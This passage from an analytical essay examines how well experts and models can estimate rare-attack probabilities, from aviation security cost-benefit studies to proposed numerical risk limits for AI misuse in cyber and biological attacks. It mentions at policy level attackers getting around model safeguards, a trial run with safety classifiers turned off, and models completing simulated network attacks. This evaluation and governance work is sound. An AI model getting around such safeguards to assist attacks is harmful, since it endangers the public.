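Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that experts do slightly worse than chance. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 specialists. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as more, less or about the same of something. On average, the specialists did about as well as someone who gave each outcome a probability of one third, and by some comparisons slightly worse. Brown and Cox reported this average result fairly, but it doesn't mean that the experts knew nothing.

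A common scoring method adds the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Equal probabilities for three outcomes always score 0.67. Suppose an expert gives her favourite outcome 80 percent and the other two 10 percent each, and her favourite occurs half the time. She picks the right outcome more often than chance would, but her average score is 0.76, which is worse than equal probabilities. Giving her favourite 50 percent and the others 25 percent each would have scored 0.63, which is better than equal probabilities. Her problem is overconfidence, which feedback can reduce.

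Tetlock also found large differences between experts. Those who drew on many ideas and qualified their judgements did slightly better than chance, while those who applied one big idea to everything did worse. Simple rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue, beat nearly all the experts. Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments for an American intelligence research agency, and the best participants were consistently accurate, mostly on questions that events would settle within about a year. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious.

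This is better evidence for expert judgement than Brown and Cox's summary suggests, and it supports Ezell and Collins's complaint that Brown and Cox had dismissed intelligence analysts too quickly. But it doesn't validate estimates of rare attacks. Analysts soon learn whether their forecasts of elections, ceasefires and troop movements were right, whereas someone who estimates the annual probability of a biological attack may get no useful feedback in her whole career.

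Beating random guesses is also too low a standard for forecasts of rare events. If an attack has a true probability of 1 percent a year, an expert who says 5 percent does far better than a coin toss, which is equivalent to a forecast of 50 percent. Her estimate is still five times too high, which could be enough to reverse a decision about a security measure or a licence. The usual score barely reflects errors of this size. In a year without an attack, forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent differ by about 0.0001 in their score for the attack outcome, so an organisation could score its experts every year and still not learn which of them to trust.

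### Frequent attacks and rare catastrophes

When attacks are frequent, a single year of data can be enough to reject a forecast. If a model predicts 15 hijackings a year and only three occur, the chance of three or fewer under the model is about 1 in 5,000, assuming the hijackings are independent.

Some researchers hope to use frequent attacks to estimate the rate of rare ones. Downes and Hobbs describe work by Aaron Clauset and colleagues on a database of about 30,000 terrorist acts from 1968 to 2006, some 11,000 of which killed or injured someone. Clauset's team found a power law, in which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as their severity increases. If 100 attacks a year kill at least ten people, and the frequency of attacks that kill at least *x* is proportional to 1/*x*¹·⁴, then attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would occur about once every six years.

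The large number of small attacks makes this method more informative than a count of catastrophes. However, the result is sensitive to the exponent, and the frequency rises to 0.40 a year with 1.2 instead of 1.4 and falls to 0.06 with 1.6. The method also assumes that large attacks come from the same process as small ones. That might be reasonable for bombs of different sizes, but a biological attack requires different skills, and a record of bombings contains little information about how many groups have them. A power law describes all attacks together, so it can't provide the probability of an attack on a particular site.

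Analysts can also simulate the attackers and test the parts of the simulation separately. The US Transportation Security Administration and Boeing built such a model for aviation, the Risk Management Analysis Tool. It uses estimates of terrorists' resources, capabilities and preferences to simulate how they gather intelligence and how they plan and choose attacks. The agency used it to estimate how much each security programme reduced risk.

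In 2012 RAND, a policy research organisation, published an assessment of whether the model was valid for that purpose. RAND found that the model helped the agency understand terrorism risk but needed more precise inputs than experts or science could supply. Stewart and Mueller (2014), who study the costs and benefits of aviation security, report that the review found several key deficiencies.

The model already included much of what the Academies committee had recommended, since its simulated attackers observe, choose and adapt. RAND's verdict therefore suggests that simulating an attacker instead of using fixed probabilities doesn't by itself produce a reliable forecast. Testers can measure how often screeners find prohibited items by trying to carry some through a checkpoint. If screeners catch 60 of 100 items, the detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent, at least for attackers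 who behave like the testers. No comparable test can measure terrorists' preferences, so an analyst who multiplies a well-measured detection rate by a guessed attack probability gets a result no more reliable than the guess.

### The National Academies' 2023 report

Congress asked for a study of how well risk analysis works for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and the National Academies published the first part in 2023. The study committee found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of either. It noted that expert judgement is often all analysts have for some of these risks. It considered the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", given the uncertainties and decision makers' different attitudes to risk.

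The report is more favourable to modelling attackers than some earlier Academies studies. It notes that Academies reports from 2006 to 2013 had largely concluded that analysts could not feasibly model an adversary's intent with methods such as probabilistic risk assessment. A 2016 study of the Fukushima nuclear accident then accepted that risk assessments could include intent. According to the 2023 report, methods for assessing nuclear terrorism progressed slowly during the 2010s, mostly through refinements of existing ones, so the change did not follow a breakthrough in forecasting. The Academies now accept that analysts can represent an attacker's intent in a model, but this does not imply that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

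One method in the report is to set extreme bounds on a probability and then narrow them. For example, an analyst might first assume that the annual probability of a terrorist nuclear attack is between 1 in 10 and 1 in a million. No such attack has occurred in the 81 years since 1945. If the probability had been constant, that record would rule out anything above about 3.6 percent a year at the 95 percent confidence level. This lowers the top of the range from 10 percent to about 3.6 percent but leaves the bottom at 1 in a million. Even the new upper bound is doubtful, because terrorist groups, nuclear stockpiles and security have all changed greatly since 1945.

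The committee saw more value in analyzing smaller problems, such as how likely a particular border detector is to pick up a given level of radiation, or how often inspectors should visit each facility. Analysts can test a detector thousands of times. They can also compare two designs for the same facility without knowing how often anyone will attack it, as long as the design doesn't affect how often attackers try.

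## Whether security decisions need an attack probability

Nobody can check most forecasts of catastrophic attacks, so it matters how many security decisions depend on them. Officials can avoid committing to a single attack probability in four ways. They can calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself, assume the attack happens and compare the results, rank risks against each other, or look for measures that help at every plausible probability.

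### A threshold of 2 percent a year

Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and halves the loss from an attack that would otherwise cost $10 billion. It saves $5 billion if the attack occurs, so it pays for itself if the attack probability is above 100 million/5 billion, or 2 percent a year. In general:

Break-even probability = annual cost / (loss from the attack × share of the loss prevented)

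An official who uses this formula doesn't have to decide whether the probability is 3 percent or 30 percent, because the measure is worth buying either way. She still has to judge whether it is above 2 percent, and the formula provides no evidence about that. The threshold is also uncertain. If the attack could cost $5 billion to $20 billion, and the measure could prevent 25 to 75 percent of the loss, the break-even probability is between 0.7 and 8 percent.

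The threshold also depends on how attackers react. If the measure deters half of them from attacking anywhere, it saves $7.5 billion per attack that would otherwise have occurred, and the threshold falls to 1.3 percent. If that half instead strikes an unprotected target where the loss is $8 billion, the saving is $3.5 billion and the threshold rises to 2.9 percent. If all of them switch targets, the threshold rises to 5 percent.

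### Air marshals and cockpit barriers

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the method to hijackers who try to crash an airliner into a building, as on 11 September 2001. They first estimated what share of attempts existing security would stop. They assumed that each of 11 layers of security before boarding has a 10 percent chance of stopping the hijackers, which gives 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69 percent, for all 11 together. Passengers, crew, other police officers on board and hardened cockpit doors raise the total to 93 percent. They then calculated what three further measures would add, including a secondary barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit while the crew has the main door open in flight.

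| Measure | Annual cost | Extra share of attempts stopped | Break-even frequency for a $50 billion loss | Range for other losses and effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 0.5% a year | 0.1% to 4.5% |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 2% a year | 0.3% to 22% |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 attacks a year | 30% to 12 attacks a year |

Stewart and Mueller leave the decision-maker to judge whether the actual probability is higher than the threshold. That judgement is easy for air marshals, because hardly anyone expects more than two such attacks a year. Stewart and Mueller also rounded the extra share up, in the marshals' favour. Their best estimate was 0.6 percent, which would raise the threshold to four attacks a year.

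However, the article is unclear about what these frequencies count. It defines the probability as the chance that an attack would succeed without the measure, but its percentages are shares of all attempts, including those that other layers of security would stop. Marshals would stop about one in ten of the hijackings that get past everything else. If officials count only those hijackings, the marshals' threshold is 24 percent a year, a tenth of the published figure. Marshals still look like a poor purchase, since they would be worth their cost only if a hijacking would otherwise succeed about every four years. But an official who compared the published threshold with the frequency of attacks that get past the other layers could easily reject a better measure.

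The authors concede that terrorists may adapt, but argue that many are less capable than officials assume and that their choice of target often looks almost random to the defender. That is a reasonable description of amateurs with homemade bombs, but it fits less well here because the article concerns a trained team repeating the most carefully planned attack on record. If such a team switched from hijacking to another method, all three thresholds would rise.

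### The whole homeland security budget

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, asked the same question about all the security spending that American governments had added since 2001, which the paper estimated at $75 billion a year. They assumed that this spending prevents 45 percent of the losses attackers would otherwise cause, and that older measures and a more watchful public prevent another 50 percent.

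| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, had it worked | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005, at most | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | The attacks of September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear explosion in Manhattan | 1 in 30 years |

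No precise forecast is needed to reject the idea that the new spending prevents losses from four car bombs a day. The nuclear case is less clear. The spending is justified only if the probability of an attack is at least 3.3 percent a year. The median answer in Lugar's survey was equivalent to about 2.2 percent, although the survey covered attacks anywhere in the world, including those by governments. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing nuclear attacks. This is a good answer because much of the $75 billion pays for measures that would do little to stop one, so the 45 percent figure is far too generous in the nuclear row.

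The table covers one type of attack at a time, but the spending works against all of them, so the benefits add up. If an attack like that of September 2001 happened every ten years and a nuclear explosion every 100 years, the spending would save $9 billion a year on the first and $22.5 billion on the second. The total of $31.5 billion is still less than half the cost. But individual measures within such a budget can still be worth their cost, as the cockpit barriers are, and Mueller and Stewart recommend testing each one.

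### Solving for risk reduction at the border

The White House requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so the Department of Homeland Security has had to apply such methods to its own rules. One of them, part of the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, required Americans returning by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or similar document. For this rule, LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a RAND study, calculated how much the rule would have to reduce terrorism risk:

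Required risk reduction = annual cost of the rule / expected annual loss from terrorism

They estimated that the rule would cost $360 million a year and that the expected loss from terrorism was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending mainly on the value assigned to a life. For its benefits to match its cost, the rule would have to remove 7 to 13 percent of all terrorism risk in the United States. When they halved and doubled the risk and tried a lower value for casualties, the range widened to between 3.5 and 35 percent.

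This version still depends on attack probabilities, because the expected loss includes them. The figures came from Risk Management Solutions, Gordon Woo's employer, which consulted experts twice a year. Its standard estimate included 450 deaths a year among commercially insured workers alone. Mueller and Stewart used historical data to estimate an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at one in 3.5 million a year, or about 85 deaths a year across the whole population. The gap doesn't prove the model wrong, since its average includes catastrophes that have never happened. But if the true loss were a fifth of the model's, the rule would have to remove between a third and two-thirds of the country's terrorism risk, and it is hard to believe a document check could do that.

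In the final rule of 2008, DHS gave a lower cost, $296 million to $314 million a year, and a required reduction of 5.5 to 14 percent at the standard risk level. It said that the benefits of homeland security rules "cannot readily be quantified" and did not claim that this rule would achieve the required reduction. A separate estimate gave DHS a stronger argument, one that did not depend on any estimate of attacks. It suggested that standard documents and new scanning technology could shorten border queues enough to save more than the rule cost.

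LaTourrette and Willis also tried basing the analysis on a single scenario. A nuclear explosion in their model costs $42 billion on average, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one every 100 years. Preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough with the model's worst case of $625 billion, and one every nearly 12,000 years with Mueller and Stewart's $5 trillion. An analyst can therefore make almost any rule look worthwhile by choosing a worse scenario. The threshold also assumes that the rule would stop the attack. LaTourrette and Willis preferred to use the overall risk for broad measures like this one, partly because a single scenario leaves out attackers who switch to another method.

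### The argument over body scanners

Airport body scanners show what happens when an agency does not publish its analysis. The Department began deploying them in 2010, and Mueller and Stewart put the cost at $1.2 billion a year. Stewart and Mueller estimated that the scanners would have to face at least 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year for an official to be 90 percent sure that they were worth the money. They wrote in 2011 that they could find no official cost-benefit study, although the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had called one important. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had begun one in June 2010, but the risk analysis, part of TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), remained classified until April 2024.

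TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) records that a federal appeals court ordered the agency to take public comments on the scanners. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that the analysis for the proposed rule lacked even a break-even calculation. Harper, Mueller and Stewart argued that the risk of dying in a terrorist attack on a flight was already acceptably low by the standards the agency applied to other dangers.

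The final rule did include a break-even table. According to GAO, the rule put the total cost at $2.146 billion for 2008 to 2017, or about $215 million a year. That is less than a fifth of the critics' figure, though the two may not cover the same number of machines. A break-even frequency is proportional to cost, so this difference alone would change it more than fivefold. Outsiders can dispute such figures only after an agency publishes them.

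### Assuming that the attack happens

Conditional risk can show which of two measures against the same attack is better value, if neither affects how often attackers try. If one measure saves 40 lives per attack for $10 million a year and another saves 60 for $30 million, the first saves twice as many lives per dollar, however rare the attack is.

The same analysis can't show whether either measure is worth buying. A measure that costs $100 million a year and would save 1,000 lives in an attack costs $100,000 per life saved if the attack happens every year. If the attack probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, it costs $100 million per life, and at 1 in a million, $100 billion. The conditional result is 1,000 lives in every case, so an official who relied on it alone could justify unlimited spending on attacks that will almost certainly never occur. If she values a life at $6 million, the higher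 of the two figures in the RAND study, she is back to a break-even analysis, in which the measure is worth buying only if the attack probability is above 1.7 percent a year.

Mueller and Stewart think that officials favour worst cases partly because a frightening outcome can justify almost any expense. They quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier's point that worst-case reasoning can support either side of an argument. For example, a new nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Regulators can limit the spending by specifying which attack to plan for, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its design basis threat.

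### Ranking within a fixed budget

A relative ranking is useful to an official who only has to divide a fixed sum. She can send more to New York than to Columbus, Ohio, without knowing how often terrorists will attack either. But Mueller and Stewart note that New York is also more likely than Columbus to suffer a tsunami, and nobody would fund tsunami defences for that reason alone. Like the normalised chart in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, a ranking of cities can't show whether the total spending is right.

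A bad scoring rule can distort even the ranking. Mueller and Stewart cite a Congressional Research Service analysis of a method the Department often used, which gave a target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the two scores. A target that scored 80 and 0 would rank above one that scored 55 and 20, even though nobody would ever attack the first. Multiplying the scores would give the first target a risk of zero.

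### Measures that pass at every plausible estimate

An official can also ask whether a measure is worth buying across her whole uncertainty set. The aviation table makes this easy to test. Suppose specialists could defend any frequency of attempted hijackings from 5 to 25 percent a year:

- Secondary barriers pass everywhere, because their highest threshold is 4.5 percent.
- Air marshals fail everywhere, because their lowest threshold is 30 percent.
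- Armed pilots pass throughout the range if a successful attack would cost at least $50 billion. At $10 billion the thresholds run from 5.5 to 22 percent, so the decision depends on the probability.

This test is stricter than minimax choice because it can leave a measure undecided, while minimax always selects an option. It settles two of the three cases without a single best estimate, but only because the specialists' range excludes very low and very high frequencies. If they extended the range down to 0.01 percent, the barriers would no longer pass at every frequency in it. If an official says she can't rule out any frequency, no costly measure will pass unless it has other benefits.

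Measures with other benefits are therefore the most reliable choices. Shorter border queues save time even if no terrorist ever tries to cross, and a better backup pump protects a reactor against accidents as well as some kinds of sabotage. Vigilance can also cost almost nothing. Mueller and Stewart note that passengers and crew, not expensive new security measures, stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners in 2001 and 2009. However, a government that has adopted all such measures must still decide whether to adopt expensive ones that work only against attacks.

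### Floods, accidents and numerical limits

A government that divides money between terrorism and other dangers has to compare them on the same scale. Suppose it could spend $100 million a year to prevent an $8 billion flood that has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year. Flood protection would then save $160 million a year on average. The security measure from the first example costs the same and saves $5 billion per attack, so it is the better purchase only if the annual attack probability is above 3.2 percent. At 2.5 percent, it would save more than it costs but less than flood protection would.

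Mueller and Stewart argue in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* that officials should treat terrorism like other hazards. In their 2011 article, they compared the 200 to 300 people a year killed by Muslim extremists outside war zones in the years after September 2001 with the 320 a year who drowned in bathtubs in the United States alone. They also cited an estimate that airport delays caused 500 extra road deaths a year by leading travellers to drive instead of fly. Such comparisons are sound for attacks that happen often enough to leave a record, but much weaker for rare catastrophes. An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 300,000 people adds an average of 300 deaths a year, more than three times the historical American average, but decades of data would probably include no such attack.

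Mueller and Stewart cite insurers as evidence that absolute estimates are possible. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, from which they inferred an attack probability below 1 in 30,000 a year. But the federal backstop covers part of the largest losses, so the premium does not reflect the full risk. Mueller and Stewart also write that analysts of nuclear plant accidents explicitly consider malevolent threats, but the Commission considers these threats without assigning them a probability.

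A numerical risk limit also requires an absolute attack probability, or a range that is entirely above or entirely below the highest probability the limit allows. Conditional risk and relative ranking can't provide either. A break-even analysis can't either, because its threshold depends on what a security measure costs, which isn't evidence of how often people attack.

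## Numerical risk limits for AI and where their misuse estimates come from

A numerical limit on misuse in an AI licence would have to state a severity, a probability, a period and a responsible party. For example, a rule could allow a developer to release a model only if doing so adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the probability that misuse will kill more than 100,000 people in a single incident within 12 months. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, but none of the laws contains such a rule. Researchers have begun to estimate the quantities it would need, mostly by asking experts.

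### The terms of a limit

The example limits marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what would exist without it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) generally prefer this form for dangers that exist without AI, and want the increase stated in absolute terms. Doubling a risk of 1 in a million adds 1 in a million, while raising a risk of 1 in 100 by 10% adds 1 in 1,000.

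The regulator must also decide whether the baseline includes AI systems already on the market. If it includes competitors' models, a developer can argue that another equally dangerous model adds almost no risk. Total risk also depends on who must meet the limit. If the limit applies to each developer separately and ten developers each use their full allowance, together they add a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

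A 12-month period fits a company's yearly planning, but it would miss an attack that takes several years to prepare. The range of harms covered also affects the figure. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket launch regulators set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A limit on biological misuse alone should similarly be stricter than one on all AI misuse.

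Other industries provide precedents but no obvious figure to copy. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These limits mainly concern accidents, for which engineers have failure records and tests.

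### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues started much of the current discussion of numerical limits for AI, although they did not propose a figure. They argued that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Such a limit also lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently by measuring them in the same units, such as expected deaths, and leaves developers free to find cheaper ways to meet it.

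Koessler and colleagues objected to binding limits mainly because AI risk estimates are still unreliable. A binding limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, so regulators might need to make their own. They therefore recommended that risk limits "inform" decisions without determining them. Companies would use the limits to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. They would then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to release. In 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its staff similar advice about the reactor safety goals. But a limit that only informs decisions loses some of its advantage over judging each estimate after it is made, because a company can cite other considerations whenever an estimate exceeds the limit.

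At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capability, without stating a probability. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds remain the most common way to decide what risk is acceptable in advanced AI.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) came closer to a numerical limit. They compared the extra cybercrime that a model might cause with a reference figure of $1 billion a year, which they took from state law. They want a common minimum that outsiders can audit, because a company with weaker standards pressures its competitors to lower theirs.

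### Severity without probability in the law

The $1 billion figure comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, both laws concern risks that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's definition applies to a single incident and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but it sets no minimum probability for a material risk. For example, it gives no figure for deciding whether a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10 million chance of 60 deaths is material.

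SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to hold a license. Anterola and colleagues note that a developer faces penalties for breaking its own framework, not for missing a standard shared across companies. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to an April 2026 Mondaq article, also sets a level of severity but no maximum probability.

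The EU's AI Act refers to the probability of harm but sets no limit on it. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Measures under its code of practice must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Under the code, which is voluntary, developers define their own measurable tiers of risk, mainly by capability. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates can be qualitative, so a developer could comply by calling a risk "low" without giving a figure.

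The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to licensing. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme. But the bill as introduced sets no maximum probability of misuse, so requiring permission to deploy would not necessarily create a numerical risk limit.

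### What developers promise instead

The largest developers define their capability thresholds by what a model can help someone do. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, has one threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. It has a higher threshold for models that could help expert-backed teams seeking to cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the High level includes meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and the Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

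Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind says how likely an attack must become before a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0 percent for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" resembles a risk limit but includes no figure. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

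Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, writing that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower biological threshold. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Both statements can be true because the higher threshold also requires exceptionally severe damage, but outsiders have no figure they can use to check the conclusion.

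Thresholds based on tests are easier to verify. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, have completed it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold in an earlier version of its policy, then dropped the category in version 3.0 without setting one, so any restrictions it placed on access to its model were voluntary.

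Anterola and colleagues would apply their rule only when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero, to avoid relying on a single lucky result. But the condition doesn't prevent that, because with the method they specify, one success in any number of attempts puts the bound above zero. Requiring the bound to exceed 5 percent would be a real test. Mythos Preview's later result would pass with a bound of about 26 percent, while GPT-5.5 would fail with a bound of about 3 percent.

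Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily prevent release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber attacks, and the company released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. That may be sensible, but neither the threshold nor the release decision measures the remaining risk.

### From the number of attackers to expected harm

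To estimate that risk, analysts extend the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula by splitting the frequency of attacks into two factors:

Expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a malicious user's chance of success compared with other available means, so it raises the third factor. AI can also attract new attackers, let each attacker try more often, or help attackers reach more valuable targets.

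Small changes in several factors can produce a large change in the expected loss. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 300, attempts per group to six, the success rate to 3 percent and the cost per success to $1.2 million, the expected loss more than triples to $64.8 million, although no factor has risen by more than half. The marginal risk is the difference, $44.8 million a year.

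Uplift also compounds when an attacker must complete several steps. If AI makes one of five steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but if it does the same for all five, the attack becomes 5.4 times as likely. Analysts therefore can't measure uplift for the whole attack by testing one step unless they know how much AI helps with the others.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyber misuse

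The research organisation SaferAI has applied this method in the most detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated the baseline for each from incident reports, case studies and expert review, using data mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. They then estimated how the four factors would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They assumed attackers could use a system's full capabilities, for example by getting around its safeguards.

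Experts had to judge what the measured benchmark scores meant for real attacks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, because each scenario required dozens of estimates from every expert. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. One expert had given a figure that was a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, apparently because they had ignored the baseline.

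For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts, and had one human specialist review the answers. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. If two quantities are each 70 percent too low, their product is 91 percent too low. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

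In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated more risk with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, they estimated less. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method. For example, the most likely loss without AI might be $10 million, while a few very costly attacks raise the average to $20 million. If a simulated expert repeats the $10 million figure and leaves out the costly attacks, the estimated average falls to about $10 million even though AI has changed nothing.

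Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that specialists can identify points of disagreement. Their models are also becoming outdated, since the best score on Cybench was 55 percent when they ran the analysis and is now about 93 percent, according to Anterola and colleagues. In DHS's 2008 poll, Vicki Bier was one of the experts who had doubts about relying on probabilistic risk assessment alone. She advised on or reviewed the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), although this does not imply that she endorses it.

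### A cyber estimate set against $1 billion

Anterola and colleagues' model shows how a regulator might compare such an estimate with a limit. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, taken from *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's estimate draws on surveys of victims and data on security spending. Anterola and colleagues then assume how much an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would increase each kind of attack if anyone could use it, and arrive at an additional cost of $67.9 billion a year.

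To keep the additional harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent (1/67.9) of what public access would give them. GovAI's estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so if everything else stays the same, the permitted share could be anywhere from 7.4 percent down to 0.74 percent. Nobody has measured whether identity checks and monitoring can achieve either figure.

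Public access would meet the $1 billion figure only if the estimate of additional harm were about 68 times too high. That is a large margin, but the researchers chose the attack volumes and the effects of restricting access themselves, and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. About 73 percent of the additional harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think AI helps defenders most. The statutory $1 billion also applies to a single incident, while their figure adds up many small losses over a year. A limit based on their total would mainly control routine fraud, and a model could meet it while still creating an unacceptable chance of one enormous attack.

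A question about a single large attack fits a licence better. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. In a scenario where AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite tools for breaking into computers, their median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The question specifies a severity and a period, as a limit would, but the answers are judgements, which GovAI collected in 2025, before the release of Mythos Preview.

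### A survey on biological risk

There is even less evidence about biological misuse. Anterola and colleagues do not estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm a successful one would cause, and they conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical minimum standard.

Other researchers have asked experts for the overall probability directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked about the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives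 these medians for the specialists:

| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of genetic-material orders | 0.4% |

If AI caused the whole difference between the first two rows, it would add 1.2 percentage points, 120 times the 1 in 10,000 limit in the example licence. The institute says the safeguards in the last row bring the risk close to its baseline, but the remaining 0.1 percentage points would still be ten times the limit.

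These figures are less useful for a licence than they look. A forecaster who learns that AI has matched expert virologists may raise her estimate partly because she infers that AI is progressing quickly in general. The difference between two rows then doesn't isolate the effect of one capability, let alone of one company's model. Such a limit also requires experts to distinguish 0.30 percent from 0.31 percent, a far smaller difference than those the survey reports.

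Most survey participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This is evidence that the specialists underestimated AI progress, but not much evidence about whether they judged the risk of an epidemic correctly.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured one part of the chain instead of asking experts to estimate it. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned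 off. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

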